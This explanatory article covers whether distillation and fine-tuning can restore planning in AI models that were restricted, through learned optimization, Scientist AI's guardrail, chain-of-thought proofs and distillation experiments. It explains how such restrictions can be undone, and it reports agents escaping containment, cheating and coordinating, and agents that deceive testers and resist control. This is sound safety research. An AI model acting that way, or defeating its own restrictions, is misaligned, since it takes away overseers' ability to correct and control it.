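# Reasoning distillation and fine-tuning as ways to restore planning in restricted AI models

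## What would a restriction on planning be, and what would count as undoing it?

Reasoning distillation and fine-tuning are two ways to give an AI model abilities it did not show before. In reasoning distillation, a developer trains one model on the written reasoning of another, usually stronger, model. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers mostly use these techniques to get cheaper or more specialised models. They also matter for safety proposals that would limit how well advanced AI systems can plan, because either technique might restore a limited model's ability to plan.

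Planning means choosing an action by working out and comparing the outcomes of several sequences of actions. A chess player is planning when she thinks through her opponent's replies before she moves, but not when she makes the move that usually works in such positions, even if it is the same move. This is a large part of why planning is hard to restrict, since an observer sees the move but seldom how the player chose it.

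### Weights, outputs and further training

A language model is a neural network. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce text. The developer picks a measure of success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's score on that measure, so no programmer chooses the weights one by one.

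Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines and train it further without asking permission. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Someone who can only send questions to a company's server gets only the model's outputs. They can't change that model, but they can use its outputs to train a different one. The model that wrote the outputs is then called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. If the teacher also shows its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it writes on the way to an answer, the student's developer can train on that too.

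Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples to imitate, such as a thousand questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. So supervised fine-tuning needs a source that can already do the task, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success.

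### A puzzle with 81 sequences

In a small puzzle, the player starts at 5 and must reach 11 in exactly four moves. Each move adds 4, doubles the number, or subtracts 3. Only one of the 81 possible sequences works: double, subtract 3, double, subtract 3. It goes from 5 to 10, 7, 14 and then 11.

A player who always takes the move that lands closest to 11 doubles to 10, adds 4 to reach 14, and subtracts 3 to reach 11 one move too early. The fourth move has to leave 11, and the closest it can land is 8. The correct second move goes from 10 down to 7, which is farther from 11 but lets the player land on 11 with the fourth move. A player who guesses a sequence at random has a 1 in 81 chance of succeeding, or about 1.2%.

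A restricted model behaves like one of these two players, either guessing or following a rule of thumb that ends on 8. A restored model gives the right sequence, and still gives correct ones when the starting number, the target and the moves change.

The comparing could happen in three places. In internal planning, it happens inside the network's computation, and the model's first word is already "double", with no intermediate text. In written planning, the model writes out steps before it answers ("doubling gives 10; from 10, adding 4 gives 14"), and each line becomes input for the next. In the third arrangement, ordinary software outside the model lists the 81 sequences and calls the model only to do the sums or to judge which positions look promising. Language Agent Tree Search, which *Agentao* (2026) describes in a survey of language-agent designs, works roughly like this, with a tree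 search over the courses of action an agent might take. A programmer wrote the search in this arrangement, so the model need not be able to plan.

### Learned optimization, and why some people want less of it

The vocabulary for planning that nobody programmed comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Most neural networks are also products of optimization that run no search themselves. But training can produce a network that does, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimization (*mesa* is Greek for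 below, the opposite of *meta*). A plainer name is learned optimization, meaning search toward a goal that a model carries out itself because training produced that search, not because a programmer wrote it. The 2019 paper was about computation inside the network, but this definition also covers written planning if training produced the habit. It doesn't cover search by outside software.

Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates; singling out one of the puzzle's 81 sequences takes a little over six. Training has a budget of *P* bits and has to serve *N* different situations, each of which needs its own solution. It can spend the budget on ready-made rules of thumb for every situation, or spend *f*(*x*) of it on building a model that does *x* bits of searching by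 itself each time. The total effort that reaches any one situation is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

As an invented example, let *P* be 500 and *f*(*x*) be 5*x*². With 10 situations, rules of thumb alone deliver 50 bits to each, and adding the best amount of search raises that only to 50.5. With 100 situations, rules of thumb alone deliver 5 bits to each, and the best policy uses the entire budget to build a searcher that delivers 10. More varied tasks therefore favor search. The simplified model makes many assumptions that the paper admits are questionable, but it does explain why the paper suggests keeping training tasks narrow as one way to discourage learned optimization. The same reasoning suggests a weakness in that approach, because anyone who later trains the AI model on a wide range of problems raises *N* again.

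They give two reasons for concern. A system might run a powerful search that its programmers never intended, and take extreme actions in pursuit of its objective. Or the programmers might want the system to search, but it might pursue the wrong objective. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" fit its training equally well, so it could have learned either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may steer competently to the wrong place. A model with only rules of thumb can fail there too, but a model that searches can pursue its mistaken objective through situations that training never covered. If developers could reliably prevent learned optimization, they might not need to solve this second problem, which is the main attraction of restricting it.

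In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described this as a worry about future systems. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. Incidents like these make the worry less abstract, but they don't settle whether the agents ran a learned search inside the network. Under the 2019 definition, that depends on the network's internal structure, which behaviour alone can't establish. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

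### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction is a deliberate limit on a model's planning. A developer can impose one in four ways, which differ greatly in how much work it would take an outsider to undo the restriction.

Planning is withheld when the developer never trains it. A company might build a model for translation and keep puzzles, games and worked solutions out of its training data. Planning is suppressed when the ability exists and the developer trains the model to keep it hidden. For example, a model that could solve the number puzzle goes through further training until it answers every such question with a poor guess. (Researchers have built locked models of this kind on purpose, to see whether fine-tuning brings the ability back.)

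An architectural restriction limits planning through the model's design. A developer might build a network with few layers and no room to write intermediate text, so that it has to answer at once. Hubinger and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that can never be an optimizer because it stores a separate answer for every possible input. They expect a model that can save and recall information to be more prone to learned optimization, because storing results gives it more time to compute. A restriction on access keeps the weights or reasoning traces private without changing the model's planning, as when a company runs a strong model on its own servers and shows customers only the final answers.

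Withheld and suppressed planning can look identical from outside, because both models fail the puzzle. But the suppressed model has a latent ability, which is present in its parameters but not brought out by ordinary prompting, so further training may have much less to teach it. Latent ability can also arise without anyone suppressing it. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast. To predict human writing very well, a model might need more cognitive capacity than the humans it imitates, and would then waste that capacity on producing human-level text. Retraining it toward another objective might let it use the extra capacity. Cohen thought this was plausible but was unsure how easy it would be.

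### What counts as restoration

Restoration means giving a restricted model, or a copy of it, the planning performance that the restriction was meant to prevent. Only performance matters, whether the restored model plans internally or in writing. Memorised answers don't count. A model that has memorised "double, subtract 3, double, subtract 3" will fail when the target changes from 11 to 18, which also has exactly one solution (double, subtract 3, double, add 4).

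Planning can be partly restored. If the restricted model solves 1% of fresh puzzles, an unrestricted one solves 90%, and the restricted model solves 60% after further training, the training has recovered 59 of the 89 missing percentage points, or about two thirds. A restriction achieves little if someone can undo it with a small fraction of the resources needed to train a planner from scratch. The most that restricting one model can do is make undoing the restriction take as many resources as starting afresh.

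Judging a model by its performance may not reveal whether it searches internally, which is what worries Hubinger and colleagues. A student might score well because it has absorbed many rules of thumb, without running any search. Conversely, a model might search internally and still fail a test because its arithmetic is poor. Outside software can also raise performance without changing the model. A restricted model combined with a program that tries all 81 sequences would solve every puzzle of that size. With twenty steps instead of four, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences, and the program would need good guesses about which ones to skip. Experiments would have to show whether a poor planner can supply those guesses.

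### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, is the best-known proposal to restrict planning by law. It targets long-term planning agents. According to the definition read out by the host of the Center for AI Policy interview, such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

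Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced reinforcement learning system, given the objective of maximising a reward that humans can withhold, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the chance. They hold that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that testing is unlikely to expose it. Cohen explained in the interview that an agent that recognises a test has every reason to behave well until the test is over, and that testers can't safely give it a real opportunity to escape. They conclude that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this type, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. In the article, they also call for mandatory reporting and production controls.

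In the interview, Cohen said a regulator might list the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, estimate the computing power needed to train such an agent, and prohibit training above that level. He called computing power a crude proxy and would not say whether the threshold should be ten to the power of twenty-something operations or thirty-something. He conceded that the rule would stop some harmless systems, and that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "magnificent". But he said nobody yet knows how to build those and tell them apart from dangerous ones, and that the rule should be loosened as the science improves.

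Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans because he thinks they will not direct their abilities toward radically superhuman activities, however good the imitation becomes. But he said in the same interview that retraining might unlock abilities that an imitator does not display. An exemption granted at release could therefore cover a model with quite different abilities a few weeks later. How a regulator could enforce such a rule after release is a separate problem.

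The words "over a long time horizon" also matter. Cohen has designed Boxed Myopic AI, a reinforcement learner that works with a person in a sealed room. It runs in separate episodes, and the current episode ends before the person can open the door. The agent could plan as thoroughly as it was able, but only the reward inside the room would count, so it would have no reason to plan for effects outside. This restricts how far ahead it plans without making it plan less well, so it could still solve the four-step puzzle.

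### Scientist AI

Bengio's own programme tries to build the restriction into how the model is made. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal case for Scientist AI's core component, a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about the consequences of its answers.

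The Predictor takes a question *y* in a context *x* and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training pushes *Q* toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating prior beliefs on a fixed set of data. Two requirements are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, an earlier processing step rewrites most source texts as records that someone made a claim, so that the Predictor treats a human's stated wishes as evidence to explain and does not adopt them. Second, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no signal ever rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers.

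Any agency the system needs is in separate code that calls the Predictor and that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail in this code uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. It then compares the two in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so with a threshold of 2 the system would withhold the answer.

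Scientist AI can reason, but it is restricted from choosing actions to bring about results. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a chain of thought does, and the Predictor evaluates them.

The safety argument is probabilistic. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far they deviate from the honest posterior, and ask what share of each group is dangerous. Causing serious harm with the guardrail in place would take coordinated errors across many answers, so they expect dangerous Predictors to be very rare in every group. Training that ignores consequences doesn't favor those few, so under their assumptions it will very probably not produce one.

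Hubinger and colleagues raised an objection to this in the 2019 paper. They suspected that predicting people, who often act as optimizers, requires machinery for reasoning about optimization, and that a model could reuse that machinery to optimize. Bengio and colleagues reply in effect that forecasting a planner's behaviour is different from planning, and that nothing in training rewards moving from forecasting to planning. This dispute would be easier to judge with a trained Predictor to examine. The two proposals also disagree about imitation. Cohen would exempt pure imitators of humans, while the 2026 paper lists learning to imitate people as a source of unwanted drives.

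A short program can turn a good Predictor into a planner. In the puzzle, the program would ask how likely each of the 81 sequences is to end on 11. The Predictor would return something near 1 for the right sequence and near 0 for the other 80, and the program would keep the best answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise leaves out deliberate human misuse and the safety of larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Within LawZero's own system, the guardrail and the audited code guard against this, but if the weights were public, whoever held them could remove either. Consequence-invariance also forbids reinforcement learning on the results of actions, a standard form of further training, so the safety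 argument would no longer apply to a Predictor trained this way.

For now, Scientist AI is a research programme. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the processing step but gives no finished algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), and its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to existing models. It has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany for researchers and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic magazine piece.

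### Where the evidence has to come from

Neither proposal supplies a released model whose planning someone could try to restore, so the evidence comes from related cases that only partly resemble a restriction on planning. Small models without reasoning training stand in for withheld planning, although what they lack usually reflects a limited budget rather than a safety decision. Models with locked abilities are the closest match for suppression, since researchers hid a skill on purpose and know what the model could do beforehand. Models with knowledge removed test whether deletion survives further training, but they mostly lost information, and a skill like planning may be harder to delete or easier to relearn. Models with hidden reasoning show what restricting access protects when the model can still plan. Architectural limits have no stand-in, and the nearest evidence concerns how much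 search a network of a given depth can do before it has to answer.

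## Can written reasoning replace search that a network cannot do internally?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so the model has the same number for hard and easy questions. If it must answer at once, any search it does has to fit into those layers. This is a good reason to expect a network with few layers to plan badly, but it no longer applies if the model can write before it answers.

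### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list using information from the tokens before it, and the next layer works on the results. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token. One trip through the layers is a forward pass, and each pass produces one token.

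A layer does thousands of calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result usually has to happen in a later layer. So a model with 40 layers can do a lot of arithmetic in one pass, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process but doesn't add layers.

A network can add up a long list of numbers in few sequential steps by adding many of them at the same time. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. One example is squaring a number, dividing by a fixed number, keeping the remainder, and repeating this a hundred times. There seems to be no general way to start the fiftieth round before finishing the forty-ninth.

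When a model writes a token, the software around it adds that token to the input and runs all the layers again, so the first layer of each pass can use a result of the previous pass. A 40-layer model that writes 500 tokens before answering goes through 20,000 layers in sequence instead of 40. However, only the token goes back to the first layer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits per pass. Later passes can also read the internal results of earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them.

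### What the proofs establish

Theorists study this limit by letting the input grow while the network's depth stays the same. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them in a class of problems called TC⁰. A logic circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input, and gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

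One problem that theorists believe lies outside TC⁰ is deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets. This is about the simplest planning problem there is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate text a transformer needs for this and harder problems:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
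|---|---|
| None | Only problems inside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems in L, which a computer can solve with working memory that grows as log *n*; probably still not route finding |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can decide by reading the input once |
| About *n*² | Route finding as well |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

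Their general result is

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

where CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer solves by writing *t* intermediate tokens. The left half means that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. The right half means that *t* tokens never give it more power than a machine with a memory of about *t* + log *n* cells. The transformer does the imitation by using its own text as the machine's memory. It records the machine's state and what the machine writes, and each pass looks up what it needs and carries out one more step. With no limit on the text, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

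Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They assumed that the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real networks do. Without a chain of thought, such a network can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates. With *T* written steps, a network of constant depth can solve anything that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. One can picture each written step as the output of one gate.

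They also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. One was modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three were repeated squaring, combining a series of shuffles, and evaluating a logic circuit. On these, models that used a chain of thought succeeded with only a few layers, while models without one needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether.

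Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, had already proved a result closer to everyday use, that a transformer of constant size can solve the two mathematical tasks they studied if it writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. Merrill and Sabharwal say transformers probably can't solve one of these tasks, a modular arithmetic problem, without writing out intermediate steps.

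These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. Experiments by Li and colleagues show that training can find them for small tasks. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't determine whether a particular 40-layer model can solve a particular ten-step problem in one pass. The claim that some problems can't be solved without written reasoning depends on widely believed but unproved conjectures. The constructions also assume slightly idealised networks, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical.

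### The 81-sequence puzzle in one pass and in writing

The number puzzle is to get from 5 to 11 in four moves, each of which adds 4, doubles or subtracts 3. It can be solved with or without written reasoning. A model that has to answer in one pass could in principle test all 81 sequences in parallel. One group of layers would compute the three numbers reachable in one move (9, 10 and 2), and the next three groups would compute the 9, 27 and 81 results after two, three and four moves. A last group would pick the sequence that ends on 11. This takes 120 calculations, but only four rounds of arithmetic and one of comparison.

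Working from both ends takes fewer rounds. Part of a layer can find the numbers reachable in two moves, which are −1, 4, 6, 7, 13, 14, 18 and 20, while another part works backwards from 11. The fourth move must start from 7 or 14, so the third must start from 3, 7, 10 or 17. Only 7 is on both lists, and it determines the whole sequence. The network needs two rounds of arithmetic and a comparison. A depth limit strict enough to prevent this would probably ruin the model for most other purposes.

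A twenty-move version is much harder to solve in one pass. Even searching from both ends takes ten rounds, with up to 59,049 sequences to follow in each direction.

A model that can write can work through the four-move puzzle one sum at a time. Each sum needs only a few passes, and each pass has to do no more than a small calculation and a choice of what to write next. Searching from both ends takes 21 sums, 12 forwards and 9 backwards, while trying every sequence would take 120. Errors accumulate over a longer search. A model that gets each sum right 99% of the time completes 21 sums without a mistake 81% of the time, but 120 sums only 30% of the time. A shallow model that plans in writing therefore depends heavily on having learned which lines to write.

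### When a depth limit leaves planning possible

Limiting a network's depth or preventing it from searching internally doesn't by itself stop it from planning in writing, though this is true only under certain conditions.

The model needs to be able to write at length. In the formal results, letting the number of tokens grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem adds little or nothing, and route finding in general may need a number that grows with the square of the size. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut the text off after a few tokens. But text generation is a loop in the software around the network, and anyone who has the weights can run that loop for longer. The only limit in the network itself is the longest input it can handle. A developer could make this limit very short to stop the model from rereading a long derivation, but a model that can read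 only a few lines would be of little use for most work. Outside software could also store the model's earlier reasoning and feed the relevant parts back.

The network must also be deep enough to carry out one step reliably. The experiments of Li and colleagues suggest that this doesn't take much depth. The model must also have learned to write useful steps. If the developer left out that training and released the weights, the restriction depends mostly on how hard it is for someone else to add it.

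A depth limit could still move the search from inside the network into its written reasoning. A model trained to search in writing is still using learned optimization, but each intermediate result has to pass through text that people can record and read.

### Training a planner's results into another network

A developer who already has a good planner can also train a network on the planner's output. The trained network might then work in any of three ways. It might have learned written search, writing out candidates and comparing them. It might have learned a fast policy, which goes straight from a situation to a good move because training stored the results of the planner's search. Or it might have learned internal search, comparing candidates before it writes anything.

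In the puzzle, a model with a fast policy begins with "double" because doubling was the right first step for many similar pairs of numbers in its training data, while a model with internal search begins with "double" because it has computed the steps that follow.

Internal search, written search and a fast policy all count as restoration, but they differ in what they mean for learned optimization. Internal search is the most worrying, since the network would be comparing plans where nobody can read them. Written search raises the same worry about mistaken goals but is easier to monitor. A fast policy runs no search of its own, so it isn't a learned optimizer, though it can still be dangerous if it is good at a dangerous task.

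#### Chess without search

Chess is the best-known case. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine that searches many moves ahead, to score the available moves in positions from 10 million games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores, using about 15 billion scored examples. During a game, the program plays the legal move that the network scores highest, without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on Lichess, an online chess site.

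The network had learned from the results of far more search than it could run in a single pass, so in this one game the limit on search during play barely reduced its performance. Training took 15 billion examples, which fits the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which rules of thumb take more training as the variety of situations grows. The rating wouldn't show whether the variety of positions also led the network to search a few moves ahead internally.

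#### Learning to write out a search

A\* (pronounced "A-star") is a route-finding algorithm from 1968. It keeps a list of places to explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *w* + *h*

where *w* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to go. If *h* is always zero, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores without any sense of direction. If *h* is perfect, A\* goes almost straight to the goal.

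In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on written records of A\* solving artificial planning tasks. The records listed each item the algorithm added to or removed from its list, with the values of *w* and *h*. According to *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026), these transformers did better than ones trained only on the finished solutions. In that paper, Opedal, Re and colleagues applied the idea to existing language models. The models had to prove a statement from facts and rules given in English, and an answer scored only if it contained a fully valid proof. The researchers first fine-tuned two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, to imitate A\* searches written out in English, and then used reinforcement learning.

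On ProofWriter, a set of fairly small problems with 9,207 training examples, the larger model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5% correct in its best version. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far bigger model, scored 79.6% with only a few examples in its prompt and no training on the task. The comparison shows that a small model can learn one kind of written search with little training, but not that it reasons better in general.

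The paper's other dataset, DeepRD, gives the best clue about where the search happens. Its problems need proofs 5 to 10 steps deep, with 4 to 8 branches to choose between. After supervised fine-tuning, models that imitated Dijkstra's undirected search were the most accurate. Models that imitated A\* with perfect estimates found short proofs when they succeeded, but they succeeded much less often. Perfect estimates require already having solved the problem, so the written searches based on them contain few dead ends. To reproduce one, the student has to choose the right branch inside the network, without exploring the others in writing. The paper concludes that perfect estimates are hard to learn when the search space is large, and suggests that more data would help. The experiment used only 2,000 training examples, so it doesn't show how much internal search a model of this size could learn,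 but these models did better when their training put the exploration into the text.

#### Learning from game-playing programs

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried to pass on search in a more general form. They trained a small network for each of four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and had it run 50 simulated continuations before each move. A program turned these searches into short English explanations that could include the chosen move, one alternative and one possible reply by the opponent. The program also replayed every move to check that it was legal. This produced 5,000 examples for each of three games and 600 for the fourth.

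They trained language models on this material in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to imitate the explanations. In on-policy self-distillation, the student wrote its own answer after seeing only the board, while a fixed copy of the same model also read the explanation. Training moved the student's probabilities for each token toward the copy's. As a control, they repeated self-distillation with moves from a simple rule-following program that did no search.

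The test was on 15 games that the models hadn't trained on, and on six sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, the results were:

| | Games won (%) | Average mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 | 24.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on search explanations | 20 | 30.3 |
| Self-distillation on the rule-following program's moves | 35 | 33.9 |
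| Self-distillation on search explanations | 45 | 36.6 |

Most of the improvement came without any search in the training data. The rule-following control accounts for 20 of the 30 points gained in games and 9.8 of the 12.5 in mathematics. Some of this gain probably reflects basic competence, since the untrained model gave a legal move in only 65% of scored attempts. The gain specific to search is smaller and less certain. This model's win rates are all multiples of five, which would fit about 20 games per condition, so the ten-point gap between the last two rows may reflect only two games. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of self-distillation gave the same game results, and neither improved mathematics.

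Adding variety to the training games helped a little. When Molfetta and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 50 versions of five games with altered rules, its average mathematics score rose from 36.6 to 39.2, though this is only one comparison.

They also checked how often the trained model chose the search program's preferred move. Its wins were concentrated where it agreed with the search and where the search rated its moves highly, which they take as a sign that the model had learned the search program's way of choosing. But a fast policy copied from a search program would also agree with it. The model could also write text before choosing a move, so this experiment can't distinguish between the three possibilities.

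#### Moving written reasoning into the weights

In *Masked Distillation*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati of Arizona State University directly tested whether a model can absorb its own written reasoning. In a version with two models, the teacher is Qwen3-4B, which writes long reasoning traces, and the student is a model with half a billion parameters. The tasks are school arithmetic and Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much like the 81-sequence puzzle. In one condition, the student trains on the teacher's entire trace and solution. In the others, it has to produce the solution from the question and either 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the trace.

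In a related paper from the same year, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, used two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees the question and part or all of a reasoning trace, while the student sees only the question. Training pushes the student to continue as if it had already read the hidden part. The results for Qwen3-4B, as percentages of problems solved, were:

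| Test | Untrained, reasoning switched off | Trained to absorb the whole trace | Trained to absorb 70% of it | Teacher, writing its full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 18.9 | 17.8 | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Graph colouring | 29.2 | 11.5 | 97.5 | 91.9 |
| Graph colouring, harder graphs | 13.7 | 10.5 | 79.5 | 45.4 |

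They trained the model on school arithmetic for the two mathematics rows and on ordinary graph colouring for the other two. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match, which usually requires trying options and backing out of dead ends.

In school arithmetic, the model internalized most of its reasoning and lost little accuracy, though it still wrote out some of its work, using about 300 tokens per answer. In the search-like task, internalizing all the reasoning failed completely and left the model worse than before training. Internalizing 70% worked very well, but that model still wrote about 3,300 tokens per problem, compared with the teacher's 6,200. In Countdown, partly trained models matched the teacher's accuracy, but they wrote more than the teacher when the puzzles had five numbers instead of three or four.

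The network could learn to colour graphs without written reasoning, though the self-distillation method had failed to teach it. When Kalwar and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on finished colourings alone, it solved 88.7% of new graphs of the type it was trained on, in about 68 tokens. The same model scored only 11.4% and 26.2% on two sets of harder graphs, with more connections and six colours, and it solved no school arithmetic problems. The paper describes this as overfitting to the training problems.

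That looks like a fast policy, which works on familiar cases and fails beyond them, but a model with a shallow internal search would also fail when a graph needed more steps than its layers could carry out. Even the short answer helps somewhat, because the model names the colours one point at a time and can read its earlier choices on each new pass. To tell a fast policy from a shallow search, researchers would need test problems that require more steps without looking less familiar, or a way to detect inside the network the colours it has considered and rejected.

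## How much reasoning ability can be copied into a small open model, and at what cost?

A model with room to write out its reasoning still has to learn which steps are useful. Reasoning distillation teaches this with examples from a stronger model, and it works well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. In early 2025, one team raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a hard mathematics exam from 27% to 50% with about 14 dollars' worth of computing. A year later, another team distilled a four-billion-parameter model that scored 83% on a newer edition of the exam. Both teams relied on strong models that other people had paid to train, and the method often fails with much smaller models. Because these tests score only answers, it is also unclear whether the distilled models learned to plan.

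### Training on another model's text

The developer first chooses problems, preferably ones whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical answer. The teacher answers each problem, often several times, and the developer stores each reasoning trace with its final answer. The developer then discards traces that reach a wrong answer, switch languages partway or solve a problem too easy to teach anything, and keeps the rest as a set of worked solutions.

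The student then learns to predict these solutions one token at a time. For a problem *x* and a teacher's text *y* of *m* tokens, the loss, which is the number that the learning algorithm reduces, is

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*yₘ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₘ*₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the problem and everything the teacher wrote before it. In the 81-sequence puzzle, suppose the trace contains "from 10, subtracting 3 gives 7" and the student is predicting the token after "gives". Putting a probability of 0.5 on "7" adds 0.69 to the loss, while 0.9 adds only 0.11.

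This method needs only the teacher's text. Another form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the student more information but requires access to those probabilities.

The loss formula also weights every token equally. When a teacher tries a wrong approach and then abandons it, the student learns to reproduce both the attempt and the reversal, and the loss includes no reward for solving the problem.

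During training, the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own, so one arithmetic mistake can put it in a position that no training example covered. On-policy distillation tries to correct this by training the student on its own attempts, as in the board-game experiments, and using the teacher's probabilities to guide it.

### DeepSeek's students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, together with six smaller student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company began by applying reinforcement learning to a model with 671 billion parameters, using simple rules to check the answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems and whole-number answers.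 R1 came from further rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which made its reasoning easier to read.

An intermediate version of R1 wrote the students' reasoning examples. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then added general examples, such as creative writing, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. The set included 395,285 mathematics examples and 211,129 programming examples. Only 1.3% were logic questions, the category closest to the 81-sequence puzzle.

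DeepSeek trained six open models on this set in two or three passes. Four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were versions of Meta's Llama with 8 and 70 billion. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the 32-billion-parameter student, its teacher and an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size. The tests are AIME, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions on which human experts averaged 69.7%).

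| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without reasoning training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

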